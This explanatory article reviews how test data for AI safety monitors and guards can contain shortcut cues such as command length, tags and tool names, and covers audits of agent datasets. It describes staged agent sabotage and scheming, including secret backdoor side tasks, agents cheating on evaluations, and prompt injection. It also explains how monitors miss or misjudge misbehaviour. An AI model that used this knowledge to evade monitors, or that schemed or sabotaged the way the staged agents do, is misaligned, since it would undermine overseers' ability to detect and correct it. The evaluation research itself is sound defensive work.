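# Shortcut features in synthetic test data for AI safety monitors, and whether real data removes them

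## What a shortcut is and how monitor test data are made

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running shell commands, editing files, sending emails or moving money. A monitor is a second system that reads the agent's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and scores them for misbehaviour or risk. To measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms, developers run it on transcripts (records of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) whose labels they already know. They stage most of the bad transcripts, either by writing them or by instructing a model to misbehave. Staging can leave traces unrelated to the misbehaviour, and auditors have found such traces in released agent datasets. A shortcut is a cue, such as one of these traces, that predicts the label in the test data but not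 in deployment. A monitor that relies on a shortcut can score well without recognising misbehaviour.

Many monitors are ordinary language models with a prompt. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind that read user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. Each writes a short analysis and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Other monitors are smaller models trained on labelled examples, or probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some monitors review sessions after they end, such as the OpenAI system described in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), which checks the company's own coding agents and sends suspicious sessions to people. A guard approves or blocks an action before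 the agent carries it out.

### Why researchers stage the bad examples

Real misbehaviour is rare. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately provoking the agents, and none at the highest level. These counts cover only what the monitor flagged, and nobody knows how much it missed. Storf and colleagues had to induce examples of scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend, because, they write, frontier models rarely scheme spontaneously. The companies that run the agents also keep the records of ordinary use, which are full of customers' files and proprietary code, so outside researchers seldom see them.

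Labelling test examples is harder than obtaining them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling an output strategic deception is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript does not show directly. In one of their examples, a model assessing loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or a reflex with no plan behind it. Lies told on instruction are also hard to label, because the model may only be playing a role. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini a persona from an honesty benchmark and then told it to stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped the persona. They think cases from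 real use are no easier to label, and perhaps harder, because there are more possible explanations.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, had begun to use monitors on its evaluation runs but lacked labelled cases for checking the monitors. It therefore built a dataset called MALT (METR, 2025).

Staging the misbehaviour avoids much of this problem, because whoever orders it knows which transcripts should contain it. But the label then depends on how each transcript was produced, so any other difference in how bad and benign transcripts are produced will also predict the label.

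### Shortcuts in earlier machine learning

Researchers on language inference ran into this problem years before anyone built agent monitors. In language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence long, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. They were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than guessing. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

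The cause was how people write when asked for a particular kind of sentence. To write a contradiction, workers used "nobody" or "no". For a neutral sentence, they added an adjective or a purpose clause, which made it longer. For one that followed from the premise, they removed words or changed "dog" to "animal". The worked example in their guidelines contained "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this primed the workers.

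They then divided each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Reliance on artefacts would produce that gap, but hard items may also be hard for other reasons, so the gap does not measure the reliance exactly. They also warn against deleting the examples that contain artefacts, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction. They recommend balancing artefacts across the labels instead.

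*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. It calls the cue behind the rule a shortcut feature or shortcut opportunity. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network passed a test on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Similarly, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the cow is on a beach.

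Shortcuts also occur in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The researchers conclude that large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities and that adding more data rarely removes them.

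### The scores, and a worked example

Researchers report monitor test results using a few measures. A flagged bad transcript is a true positive (TP), a missed bad transcript is a false negative (FN), a flagged benign transcript is a false positive (FP), and an unflagged benign transcript is a true negative (TN).

- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, report its complement, the miss rate.
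- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign transcripts that it flags.
- F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign transcripts that the monitor leaves alone. Chance is 0.5.
- AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad transcript a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5.

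F1 can overstate a monitor's performance when most test cases are bad. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines a dataset of 731 agent steps, 525 of them unsafe. Labeling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including thresholds that would produce more alarms than people could review. Storf and colleagues therefore use a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 20%. They rescale it so that a perfect monitor scores 1.0 and a random one 0.1.

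In a test set of 100 bad and 100 benign transcripts, a cue such as a particular phrase in the task description might occur in 90 of the bad ones and 10 of the benign ones. A detector that flags only the transcripts containing that phrase would have 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If the phrase occurs in 30% of both kinds of transcript in deployment, both rates become 30%.

| Measure | Test set | Deployment, equal numbers of each class |
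|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.375 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The detector is now useless. Since bad transcripts are rare in practice, the cost is larger than the table suggests. Suppose that an agent makes a million runs and 100 of them are bad. The detector flags about 300,000 runs, and 30 of those are bad, which is what a random sample of the same size would contain. (Even at the test-set rates it would raise some 99,990 false alarms to catch 90 bad runs, which is why developers of monitors care so much about low false positive rates.)

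A monitor that really recognised misbehaviour nine times in ten, with one false alarm in ten, would have exactly the same numbers in the test-set column, so no one could tell the two monitors apart by their scores on that test set.

### Three separate claims

To say that a monitor's test result rests on a shortcut is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The cue must predict the label in the test data. Anyone with the dataset can check this by building a crude detector that uses only the cue, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the hypotheses.

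For a cue to count as a shortcut, the monitor must also use it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger stress that a strong score for a crude rule does not show that any guard relies on the same cue, or even that the guard can see it. A guard's decisions may correlate with the cue only because the cue correlates with real danger. Better evidence comes from changing only the cue in a transcript and seeing whether the decision changes. The edit must not affect how safe the action is, or the changed decision may be correct. If a monitor gives varying answers to identical input, the test also needs repeated runs and a harmless dummy edit for comparison.

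To count as a shortcut, a cue must also fail in deployment. Some cues are legitimate, such as a tag that marks text as coming from an untrusted website. The tag predicts trouble because such text is a common source of trouble, so a monitor is right to use it in deployment. Finding out how a cue behaves outside a dataset requires testing it on other data, ideally from deployment.

Many artefacts are harmless to a test because they are equally common in both classes. If the phrase in the worked example occurred in 90 transcripts of each class, a detector that relied on it would flag 90% of both and do no better than chance. In part of *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues insert a misleading hint into a question, such as metadata that names a wrong answer, and label a response misbehaviour if it follows the hint and benign if it resists. The hint is plainly artificial, but it appears in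 both records of each pair and so cannot predict the label, although the wording of the two responses may still differ in ways that can. An artefact common to both classes may also reveal to the monitored model that it is being tested, which is a separate problem. For the monitor, the problem is any difference between the classes other than the misbehaviour.

### Where each kind of test data can go wrong

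The easiest way to get a bad transcript is to have one model write all of it, including the tool results. STRIDE, one of two generation pipelines from Storf and colleagues, does this. A model receives a setting, a user's task and, for bad transcripts, a hidden objective, then writes the whole transcript in a single response. A second model rates how realistic the transcript looks on a scale of 1 to 10 and sends back anything below 7 with comments. Most transcripts pass within three or four rounds.

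Differences between the classes can enter at the first step, because the two prompts differ in more than the misbehaviour. The benign prompt asks for straightforward, helpful work, while the other asks for extreme subtlety, plausible excuses and severe consequences, so the writing may be more elaborate throughout. The realism check can also introduce differences. In an early version, the rating model treated the misbehaviour as a sign that the transcript was fake, and revision removed it, so the researchers had to tell both models to ignore the misaligned actions. A final step, applied only to benign transcripts, checks whether the agent avoided actions such as searching for credentials or testing boundaries. This protects the labels but probably also discards the benign runs that look most like misbehaviour, which real traffic would contain.

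Their other pipeline, Gloom, uses one model to play the agent and another to play the computer, which invents a plausible result for each tool call. The agent's instructions tell it either to scheme or to behave well. Some of the well-behaved agents are also told to be clumsy or make accidental errors, so that odd behaviour alone does not distinguish the two classes. The simulated computer gets neutral instructions, so its unrealistic details should appear equally in both classes, unless scheming agents call tools that are harder to imitate. Shortcuts are more likely to come from the agent's prompt and from the final filter, in which a judge that is given the intended behaviour keeps only transcripts that display it.

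A sandboxed run uses real software in an isolated environment instead of an imitation computer. Storf and colleagues generated 7,500 such runs with ControlArena, an open-source toolkit. The agent gets a main task, such as adding a storage bucket to a cloud configuration. In bad runs, it also gets a secret side task, such as planting an administrator backdoor. They delete the message containing the side task from the transcript, and a program checks whether the sabotage worked. This makes the labels much more reliable, because they depend on what happened rather than on what the agent believed.

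The instruction to misbehave may leave artefacts in a run even after it is deleted. An agent given a side task as well as a main task may do more than an agent given only the main task. It may also echo its instructions. In their best monitors' explanations for correct alarms, the researchers found that the monitors occasionally relied on code comments or names that mentioned making behaviour "subtle". An agent that misbehaves unprompted might not leave such clues. Selecting runs can also introduce artefacts. The researchers dropped about 49% of the runs with a side task, because the sabotage had not succeeded and they could not tell a failed attempt from no attempt. They did not filter the benign runs this way, since those had no side task to complete. Each setting contributes equal numbers of bad and benign runs, so the setting does not predict the label, but successful sabotage may still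 be more common on particular tasks or in longer runs.

Spontaneous cases from logs involve no instruction to misbehave. METR's dataset includes unprompted transcripts in which agents cheated on METR's own evaluation tasks or behaved in related ways, alongside prompted examples and confirmed benign runs. Artefacts enter here through the search, because a case gets into the dataset only if a person or a program noticed it, so the bad class leans towards conduct that is easy to notice. If a monitor found the cases, a similar monitor will look better than it is. Storf and colleagues make the same point about filters, saying that a filter and a monitor that look for the same things in the same information will probably miss the same cases. Spontaneous cheating may also cluster on the few tasks that have a loophole, in which case the task name predicts the label.

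Taking benign transcripts from a different source than the bad ones is the surest way to create a shortcut. Transcripts from the STRIDE pipeline have a median length of about 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and those from the Gloom pipeline about 21,800. Each pipeline supplies equal numbers of bad and benign transcripts, so a short transcript is no more likely to be bad because it came from STRIDE. If all the bad transcripts had come from one pipeline and all the benign ones from the other, length alone would have separated many of them. A developer who added real logs to a staged dataset only as benign examples would create the same problem, because every sign of staging would start to predict that a transcript is bad.

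## Audits of released agent transcripts

Several datasets for testing monitors and guards are public, so anyone can check them for cues that give away the labels. In a preprint, Demirkiran and Ernstberger, both of the company Kontext, audited three of these datasets and tested whether some of the cues they found change the decisions of actual guards.

One of the datasets is the public sample of LinuxArena, which contains complete runs of agents working in live software environments. The other two, AgentDojo-Traj and AgentHarm-Traj, contain single steps. Each of their records holds the user's request, the history so far, the proposed tool call and a description of the available tools. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built these two datasets from older agent benchmarks to test guards that judge each tool call before the agent makes it. They also trained their own guard, TS-Guard,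 on data from other sources.

### Three levels of evidence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger split each record x into z, the cue under suspicion, and s, everything else needed to judge the action. The label is y, and the guard's decision g(x) is 1 for block and 0 for allow. Their three measurements roughly test whether the cue predicts the label, whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and whether the guard responds to the cue.

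Label predictability is the score of a deliberately crude rule r that reads only the cue:

S = M({(r(zᵢ), yᵢ)}), for records i = 1 to n

M can be any suitable measure, such as AUROC, F1 or balanced accuracy. A high score means the dataset's construction makes the label easy to guess.

Observed association compares how often the guard blocks records with the cue and records without it:

Δ(C) = E[g(x) | cue present, x in C] − E[g(x) | cue absent, x in C]

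C is a group of comparable records, for example only those labelled safe. Comparing only records within C prevents the label from producing the difference, but the records can still differ in many other ways.

A paired edit T replaces z with a different cue z′ and leaves s alone. For a guard that always gives the same answer to the same input, the natural measure is the share of records on which the decision flips:

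p = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))]

Most guards built on commercial models vary from call to call, and for them the flip rate misleads. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave different decisions on an original record and its edited version in about 6 to 7% of comparisons. It disagreed with itself on identical input just as often. For such guards the quantity of interest is the average change in the probability of blocking:

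Δ_T = (1/n) Σ {Pr[g(T(xᵢ)) = 1] − Pr[g(xᵢ) = 1]}

Random flips in both directions cancel out in this average. Estimating the average requires calling the model repeatedly on every version of a record, with calls for the different versions interleaved so that drift in the model's behaviour is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

### Short commands in LinuxArena

The LinuxArena sample has 932 rows, but many repeat the same run under a different monitor. After removing the duplicates, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 576 runs containing shell commands (176 attacks and 400 honest runs) from ten environments. They scored each run by its average number of characters per command, treating shorter commands as more suspicious and ignoring what the commands do. This gave an AUROC of 0.910 (95% interval 0.873 to 0.941).

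A text classifier that used short sequences of characters did slightly better. Trained on nine environments and tested on the tenth, with each environment held out in turn, it reached 0.934 overall and at least 0.900 in every environment, so the pattern is not limited to one environment. Command length reached 0.943 among runs by Claude Haiku alone, so the pattern does not arise because different models produced the two classes.

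The audit does not establish the cause of the difference, but a smaller comparison within the data suggests one. In that comparison, people had written the 74 attacks and Claude Opus had produced the 200 honest runs. The number of actions in a run predicted the label even better than command length did, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.905. The attacks averaged about 12 actions each (891 in total), and the honest runs about 62 (12,494 in total). People who write an attack by hand probably include few steps beyond those the attack needs, while a model doing an ordinary job explores, makes mistakes and checks its work. Any feature that distinguishes human from model authorship predicts the label in this comparison, even if it has nothing to do with sabotage.

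LinuxArena's makers had also published suspicion scores from a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor for these runs, and that monitor did not simply track length. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared only runs with similar command lengths, the monitor still reached 0.896, while the remaining differences in length gave 0.607. They scored each run by its most suspicious action. The honest runs had five times as many actions, and so more chances for one to look suspicious, which probably lowered the monitor's result.

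At a strict threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the monitor caught 42.9% of the attacks. Command length alone caught 22.9%, about half as many. Both figures are rough because 1% of the 200 honest runs is only two runs. The monitor may have detected the attacks without relying on this shortcut, but a new monitor with 23% recall on this sample would have done no better than command length alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger accordingly claim that the way the data were collected separates attacks from honest runs, but they do not call the benchmark invalid.

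### A tag and tool names in AgentDojo-Traj

AgentDojo tests whether agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs, 352 of them unsafe. AgentDojo's templates enclose the planted text in tags containing the word "information". All 352 unsafe steps have these tags in their history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags in its history therefore has perfect recall, a false positive rate of 37.0% and an F1 of 0.687.

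The rule improves if it also requires the current tool's name to begin with one of 11 verbs for actions with side effects, such as "send", "delete" or "update". Recall stays at 97.2%, while F1 rises to 0.802 and balanced accuracy rises to 0.894.

The way Mou and colleagues assigned the labels makes this shortcut look less serious. They used GPT-4o to identify which tools served the user's task and which served the planted one. They labelled a call unsafe if it served the planted task and changed something in the environment. They dropped calls that served the planted task but changed nothing, because the effect of those calls was ambiguous. The tag indicates a planted task and the verb indicates a change to the environment, so together they nearly match the definition of the label. The dropped calls are also the ones on which the verb would most often have helped to tell harmful from harmless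 steps of a planted task. A guard that used the same two facts would be applying a sensible, if coarse, rule. Demirkiran and Ernstberger themselves say that the tag's correlation with the label is not obviously spurious.

Whether a monitor can infer the label from the planted text alone depends on how the benign runs are collected. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses another set of AgentDojo runs and labels a run unsafe only if a program verifies that the agent completed the planted task. If the agent reads the planted text but ignores it, the run is labeled safe and still contains the text. If such runs are common enough, detecting the text alone does little to help a monitor tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

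Of the 51 tools in AgentDojo-Traj, 40 appear with only one label, and these 40 account for 776 of the steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that stores the majority label for each tool name in the training data and predicts the overall majority label for tools absent from that data. The table's F1 was 0.901 in grouped cross-validation, where they divided the interactions into five parts, built the table on four and tested it on the fifth. The F1 fell to 0.495 in a group holdout, where they built the table on three of the four domains (banking, travel, workspace and Slack) and tested it on the remaining one.

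Most of the fall occurs because only 17.3% of the steps in a held-out domain use a tool that also appears in the other domains.

| Steps in held-out domains | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name known (211) | 137 | 6 | 64 | 4 | 0.797 | 0.508 |
| Tool name new (1,009) | 0 | 209 | 0 | 800 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
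| All (1,220) | 137 | 215 | 64 | 804 | 0.495 | 0.658 |

The table labels every step with a new tool name "safe", so it misses all the unsafe ones. It flags nearly every step with a known name. Its F1 on those steps is 0.797 because a high share of them are unsafe, but its balanced accuracy there is no better than chance. The overall balanced accuracy of 0.658 reflects the fact that tools shared between domains, which are the ones the table flags, occur mostly in unsafe steps. It is not evidence that the table distinguishes dangerous tools from safe ones.

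### Holding out whole groups

A monitor trained on a random part of AgentDojo-Traj and tested on the rest could get a good score by memorising tool names. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend holding out whole domains to expose this. The holdout matters less for a commercial model that was never trained on these labels.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used the same diagnostic on a larger scale, but on prompts instead of agent transcripts. Fomin trained probes to recognise malicious prompts in 18 datasets, with 105,000 prompts in total. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both the training and test data, and a pooled AUROC of 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. The gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

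Some of these datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only benign ones, so a probe can predict the label by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. One-sided datasets cannot explain the whole gap, however, because the weighted gap was 12.5 points among five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportions.

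Fomin also looked for the features responsible. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset i in turn and calculated a retention score:

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A feature scores near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and near zero or below if its weight vanishes or changes sign when one particular dataset is left out. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

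That estimate is probably too high, at least if "shortcut" means a cue with no bearing on the danger. A dataset may be the only source of a certain kind of attack. Holding it out would then leave the classifier with no training examples of that attack, so a feature that correctly detects it would lose its weight and the classifier would do badly on the held-out dataset. The drop in a group holdout therefore reflects both missing training examples and reliance on artefacts. Separating the two requires looking at the errors, as in the breakdown of the tool-name table.

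A good result in a group holdout doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The text classifier in LinuxArena was always tested on an environment it had not seen, and it still reached 0.934, probably because the same collection process supplied the attacks and honest runs in all ten environments and left its traces in each. Holding out a group reveals only shortcuts that differ between groups. For LinuxArena, it would be more informative to hold out attacks by origin, tuning a monitor on attacks by people and testing it on attacks by models, or the reverse.

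### Class balance and counting units in AgentHarm-Traj

AgentHarm measures whether agents will carry out harmful tasks at a user's request. In the 731 steps of AgentHarm-Traj, the danger comes from the user, not from anything planted in the agent's data. Mou and colleagues labelled every tool call made for a benign request safe. They labelled calls made for a malicious request unsafe, or potentially unsafe if the tool was not itself harmful. Their main results use a strict mode that counts potentially unsafe calls as unsafe, which yields 525 unsafe steps and 206 safe ones. In this mode the label depends only on the request, so even a harmless web search counts as unsafe if the request is malicious.

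That imbalance produces the high F1, mentioned earlier, of a rule that calls every step unsafe:

F1 = 2 × 525 / (2 × 525 + 206 + 0) = 1050 / 1256 = 0.836

Four of the eight systems in Mou and colleagues' comparison scored lower than this. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 0.848. Its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 161 of the 206 safe steps.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for the F1 of a rule that always answers "unsafe": 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of test cases that are unsafe. Most of their paper concerns benchmarks for acting agents, but one of their four benchmarks, R-Judge, tests how well a model judges stored agent records, which is a monitor's task. R-Judge is nearly balanced, with 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe, but always answering "unsafe" still gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested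 scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Two other models in Wang and colleagues' results had nearly the same F1 despite very different accuracy on benign records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the benign records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of them, and its F1, calculated from the other reported figures, was about 0.70. Balanced accuracy was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

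Other test sets are even more lopsided. *RePolicy* (2026) evaluates guards on six test sets. One has 583 unsafe records and 126 safe ones, so a guard that always answers "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.90. Another has 2,653 unsafe records and no safe ones, so the same guard would get a perfect score, and the set can't be used to measure false positive rates.

The result also depends on whether steps or interactions are counted. TS-Guard's F1 on AgentHarm-Traj is 0.902 when every step counts equally. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated it with every interaction counting equally and got 0.719. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and the 125 benign ones 1.65, so counting by interaction halves the weight of the unsafe class.

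| AgentHarm-Traj | Every step counts equally | Every interaction counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share | 71.8% | 36.5% |
| TS-Guard, recall | about 97% | about 97% |
| TS-Guard, false positive rate | about 46% | about 42% |
| TS-Guard, balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| TS-Guard, F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Always "unsafe", F1 | 0.836 | 0.535 |

The recall and false positive rates are calculated from the accuracies that the two papers report. Both rates are nearly the same under the two ways of counting, so the guard performs about equally well under each. F1 changes because the number of safe cases, and therefore of possible false positives, is different. TS-Guard's lead over the constant answer is larger under the second method, at 0.184 instead of 0.066. The false positive rate deserves more attention than either F1, because a guard that blocks over 40% of harmless steps would be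 hard to use. In the looser mode, which treats potentially unsafe steps as safe, Mou and colleagues report a recall of only 77.6% for TS-Guard.

The "interactions" may not be the right unit either. Some step numbers repeat in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions, but in none of the benign ones. Several runs of the same task may have been recorded under one interaction number. Anyone using the dataset to make claims about tasks would need to resolve this first.

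AgentHarm-Traj can also be used to check whether a guard relies on tool names, because the same call with the same arguments sometimes occurs under both a malicious request and a benign one. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of these identical calls. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.922 in the unsafe contexts and 0.413 in the safe ones, and the order was not reversed in any group. The guard must therefore be using something other than the tool call. In this dataset it could be using the request, as a guard against malicious users should.

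### Changing one cue at a time

To find out which guards might depend on the AgentDojo tag, Demirkiran and Ernstberger first compared how often seven guards blocked tagged and untagged steps among the 868 safe steps in AgentDojo-Traj. All seven blocked the tagged steps more often. The difference was between 3.6 and 5.6 percentage points for five of them, 10.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 74.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which blocked 239 of the 321 tagged steps and 2 of the 547 untagged ones.

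They chose Haiku for a paired test for this reason. The test used 64 steps, all containing the tag, with eight safe and eight unsafe ones from each of the four domains. Each step had five versions:

- the original;
- one in which the tag's name described the enclosed text as untrusted external content, with the text itself unchanged;
- one in which a meaningless code replaced every tool name, while the tool descriptions and arguments stayed as they were;
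- one with both changes;
- a placebo, which altered only the spacing and line breaks of the data format around the record.

The placebo contains the same information as the original, so it measures how much the guard's decisions vary even when the information stays the same. Haiku judged every version three times in shuffled order, for a total of 960 calls. Luna later went through the same procedure. The table shows the change in the share of steps blocked, in percentage points, with exploratory 95% ranges.

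| Edit | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku, minus placebo | Luna | Luna, minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag rewritten | −8.33 | −6.77 (−12.82 to −1.61) | 0.00 | −1.04 (−4.76 to 2.60) |
| Tools renamed | +11.46 | +13.02 (4.92 to 21.72) | +1.04 | 0.00 (−3.65 to 3.24) |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. On the originals, it wrongly blocked 53% of the 32 safe steps. Rewriting the tag lowered this to about 36% and raised measured accuracy from 73.4% to 81.8%. Renaming the tools raised false alarms to 76% and lowered accuracy to 62.0%. Choosing a different name for the tag could easily reverse the ranking of two guards on this dataset.

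With both changes at once, Haiku's block rate was 2.6 points lower than on the originals, and the range for this estimate includes zero. An auditor who tested only the combined edit would have concluded that the guard was stable, a mistake that changing one cue at a time avoids.

The effect of the tag comes from a few steps. After the rewrite, Haiku blocked six of the 64 steps less often and none more often, and nothing changed in the banking domain. Renaming the tools raised blocking on nine steps and lowered it on two. But both effects had the same direction and roughly the same size in all three repetitions, which chance variation between calls would be unlikely to produce.

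Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested a compressed copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same output for the same input. Rewriting the tag flipped 3 of its 64 decisions, and renaming the tools flipped 3 of the 63 it completed. They also called GPT-5.5 once per version, and its decisions differed on at most 3 steps. An earlier run on unchanged input had already differed on 1 step, so a large effect is unlikely.

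### Why the association did not predict Luna's response

Luna blocked tagged safe steps 10.5 points more often than untagged ones, the second largest gap of the seven. But rewriting the tag had no effect on Luna on average.

The tag always contains planted text, and the steps around it differ from other steps in their requests, histories and arguments. A guard may react to the planted instructions, or to an action that appears to follow them, and would then block tagged steps more often even if the tag itself had no effect. The paired edit kept the planted text and changed only the label on it. If Luna was reacting to the text, the edit should not have changed its decisions.

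The comparison was between tagged and untagged steps, whereas the edit replaced one tag with another. A guard that reacts to any visible boundary around outside text would therefore show a large association but no response to the edit. The result rules out a large dependence on the tag's wording for Luna on these steps, but Luna could still depend on the tag in other ways, such as reacting to its presence. For Haiku, too, the edit accounts for only part of the association. On safe steps it lowered blocking by 16.7 points, while the observed difference was 74.1 points.

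Mou and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion from an association in the same dataset. Several guards had high recall but low F1 on AgentDojo-Traj, and they concluded that planted text in the history is enough to trigger an alarm. Planted text can explain only some of GPT-4o's false alarms. The model's published accuracy implies about 540 false alarms in strict mode, but only 321 safe steps contain the tag, so at least 219 of those alarms must have occurred without it.

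### Does a changed decision mean a shortcut?

Haiku's results show that the wording of a benchmark can change a guard's decisions. This counts as shortcut use only if the edits changed neither the safety of the action nor the evidence for it, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

The new tag explicitly labels the enclosed text as external and untrusted, which the old one did not. This information about risk may have helped Haiku recognise that the planted text was data and unrelated to the agent's current action, in which case the lower number of false alarms reflects better judgment. Renaming the tools removes information. The descriptions still explain what each tool does, but a careful reviewer might well become more suspicious of a call to a tool named with random characters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge both possibilities, but they had no independent readers check whether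 the edited steps still meant the same, which would take little work for 64 steps. The placebo shows that Haiku was responding to more than layout, but without such a check it remains unclear whether Haiku responded wrongly.

The steps also come from a fixed, non-random selection of tagged cases, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. The researchers made this selection after examining the labels and earlier guard outputs. They picked Haiku because it looked like the most sensitive of the seven guards. The size of its response is therefore weak evidence of how Haiku would behave on the full dataset and no evidence of how common such sensitivity is. Two guards went through the full procedure with repeated calls, and one responded.

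Even the accuracy figures depend on labels that Demirkiran and Ernstberger inherited. AgentDojo-Traj labels a step safe if it serves the user's task, although the agent may already have read planted instructions. A cautious guard could reasonably stop the agent at that point, so some of Haiku's false alarms may reflect a different policy on when to intervene.

The audit's largest limitation is that all its evidence comes from the test data, not from deployment. A company's agent will have its own tools, and it may mark outside text with a different tag or none. These 64 steps don't show whether Haiku would then raise more or fewer false alarms, because the two edits moved its false alarm rate in opposite directions.

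## Harmless inputs that carry a suspicious cue

Researchers can also test whether a monitor relies on a cue by writing harmless inputs that contain it and counting the false alarms. Unlike the paired edits with a placebo in the audit by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, this test usually compares two different sets of inputs, which may differ in more than the cue. But it takes little work and needs no labelled misbehaviour, so researchers have applied it to many safeguards. Most of these are prompt filters, monitors that read a single prompt or document and block it or let it through. There is much less evidence on monitors that read whole agent transcripts.

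### Why an ordinary test set hides these false alarms

Let q be the share of harmless inputs that contain the cue, f₁ the share of those that the monitor flags, and f₀ the share of the other harmless inputs that it flags. Then:

False positive rate = q f₁ + (1 − q) f₀

Suppose a filter flags an input only when it contains the word "ignore". If 1% of the harmless inputs in a test set contain the word, the filter's false positive rate is 1%, and its recall will also be high if the attacks in the set use the word. At a software company where 15% of harmless messages contain the word, as in "ignore this warning" or "ignore that file", the filter would block 15% of harmless messages. A test set in which every input is harmless and contains the cue has q = 1, so it measures f₁ directly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives the same reason for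 using such inputs, noting that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text may appear strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

### Words typical of harmful requests

Many filters learn from prompts that a language model wrote, and these tend to follow patterns. In the training data of a filter called WildGuard, safe prompts are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for the words that give the label away. They scored each word w for each label y by its local mutual information:

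LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Words score high when they are common and occur with one label much more often than chance would predict. The top five for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

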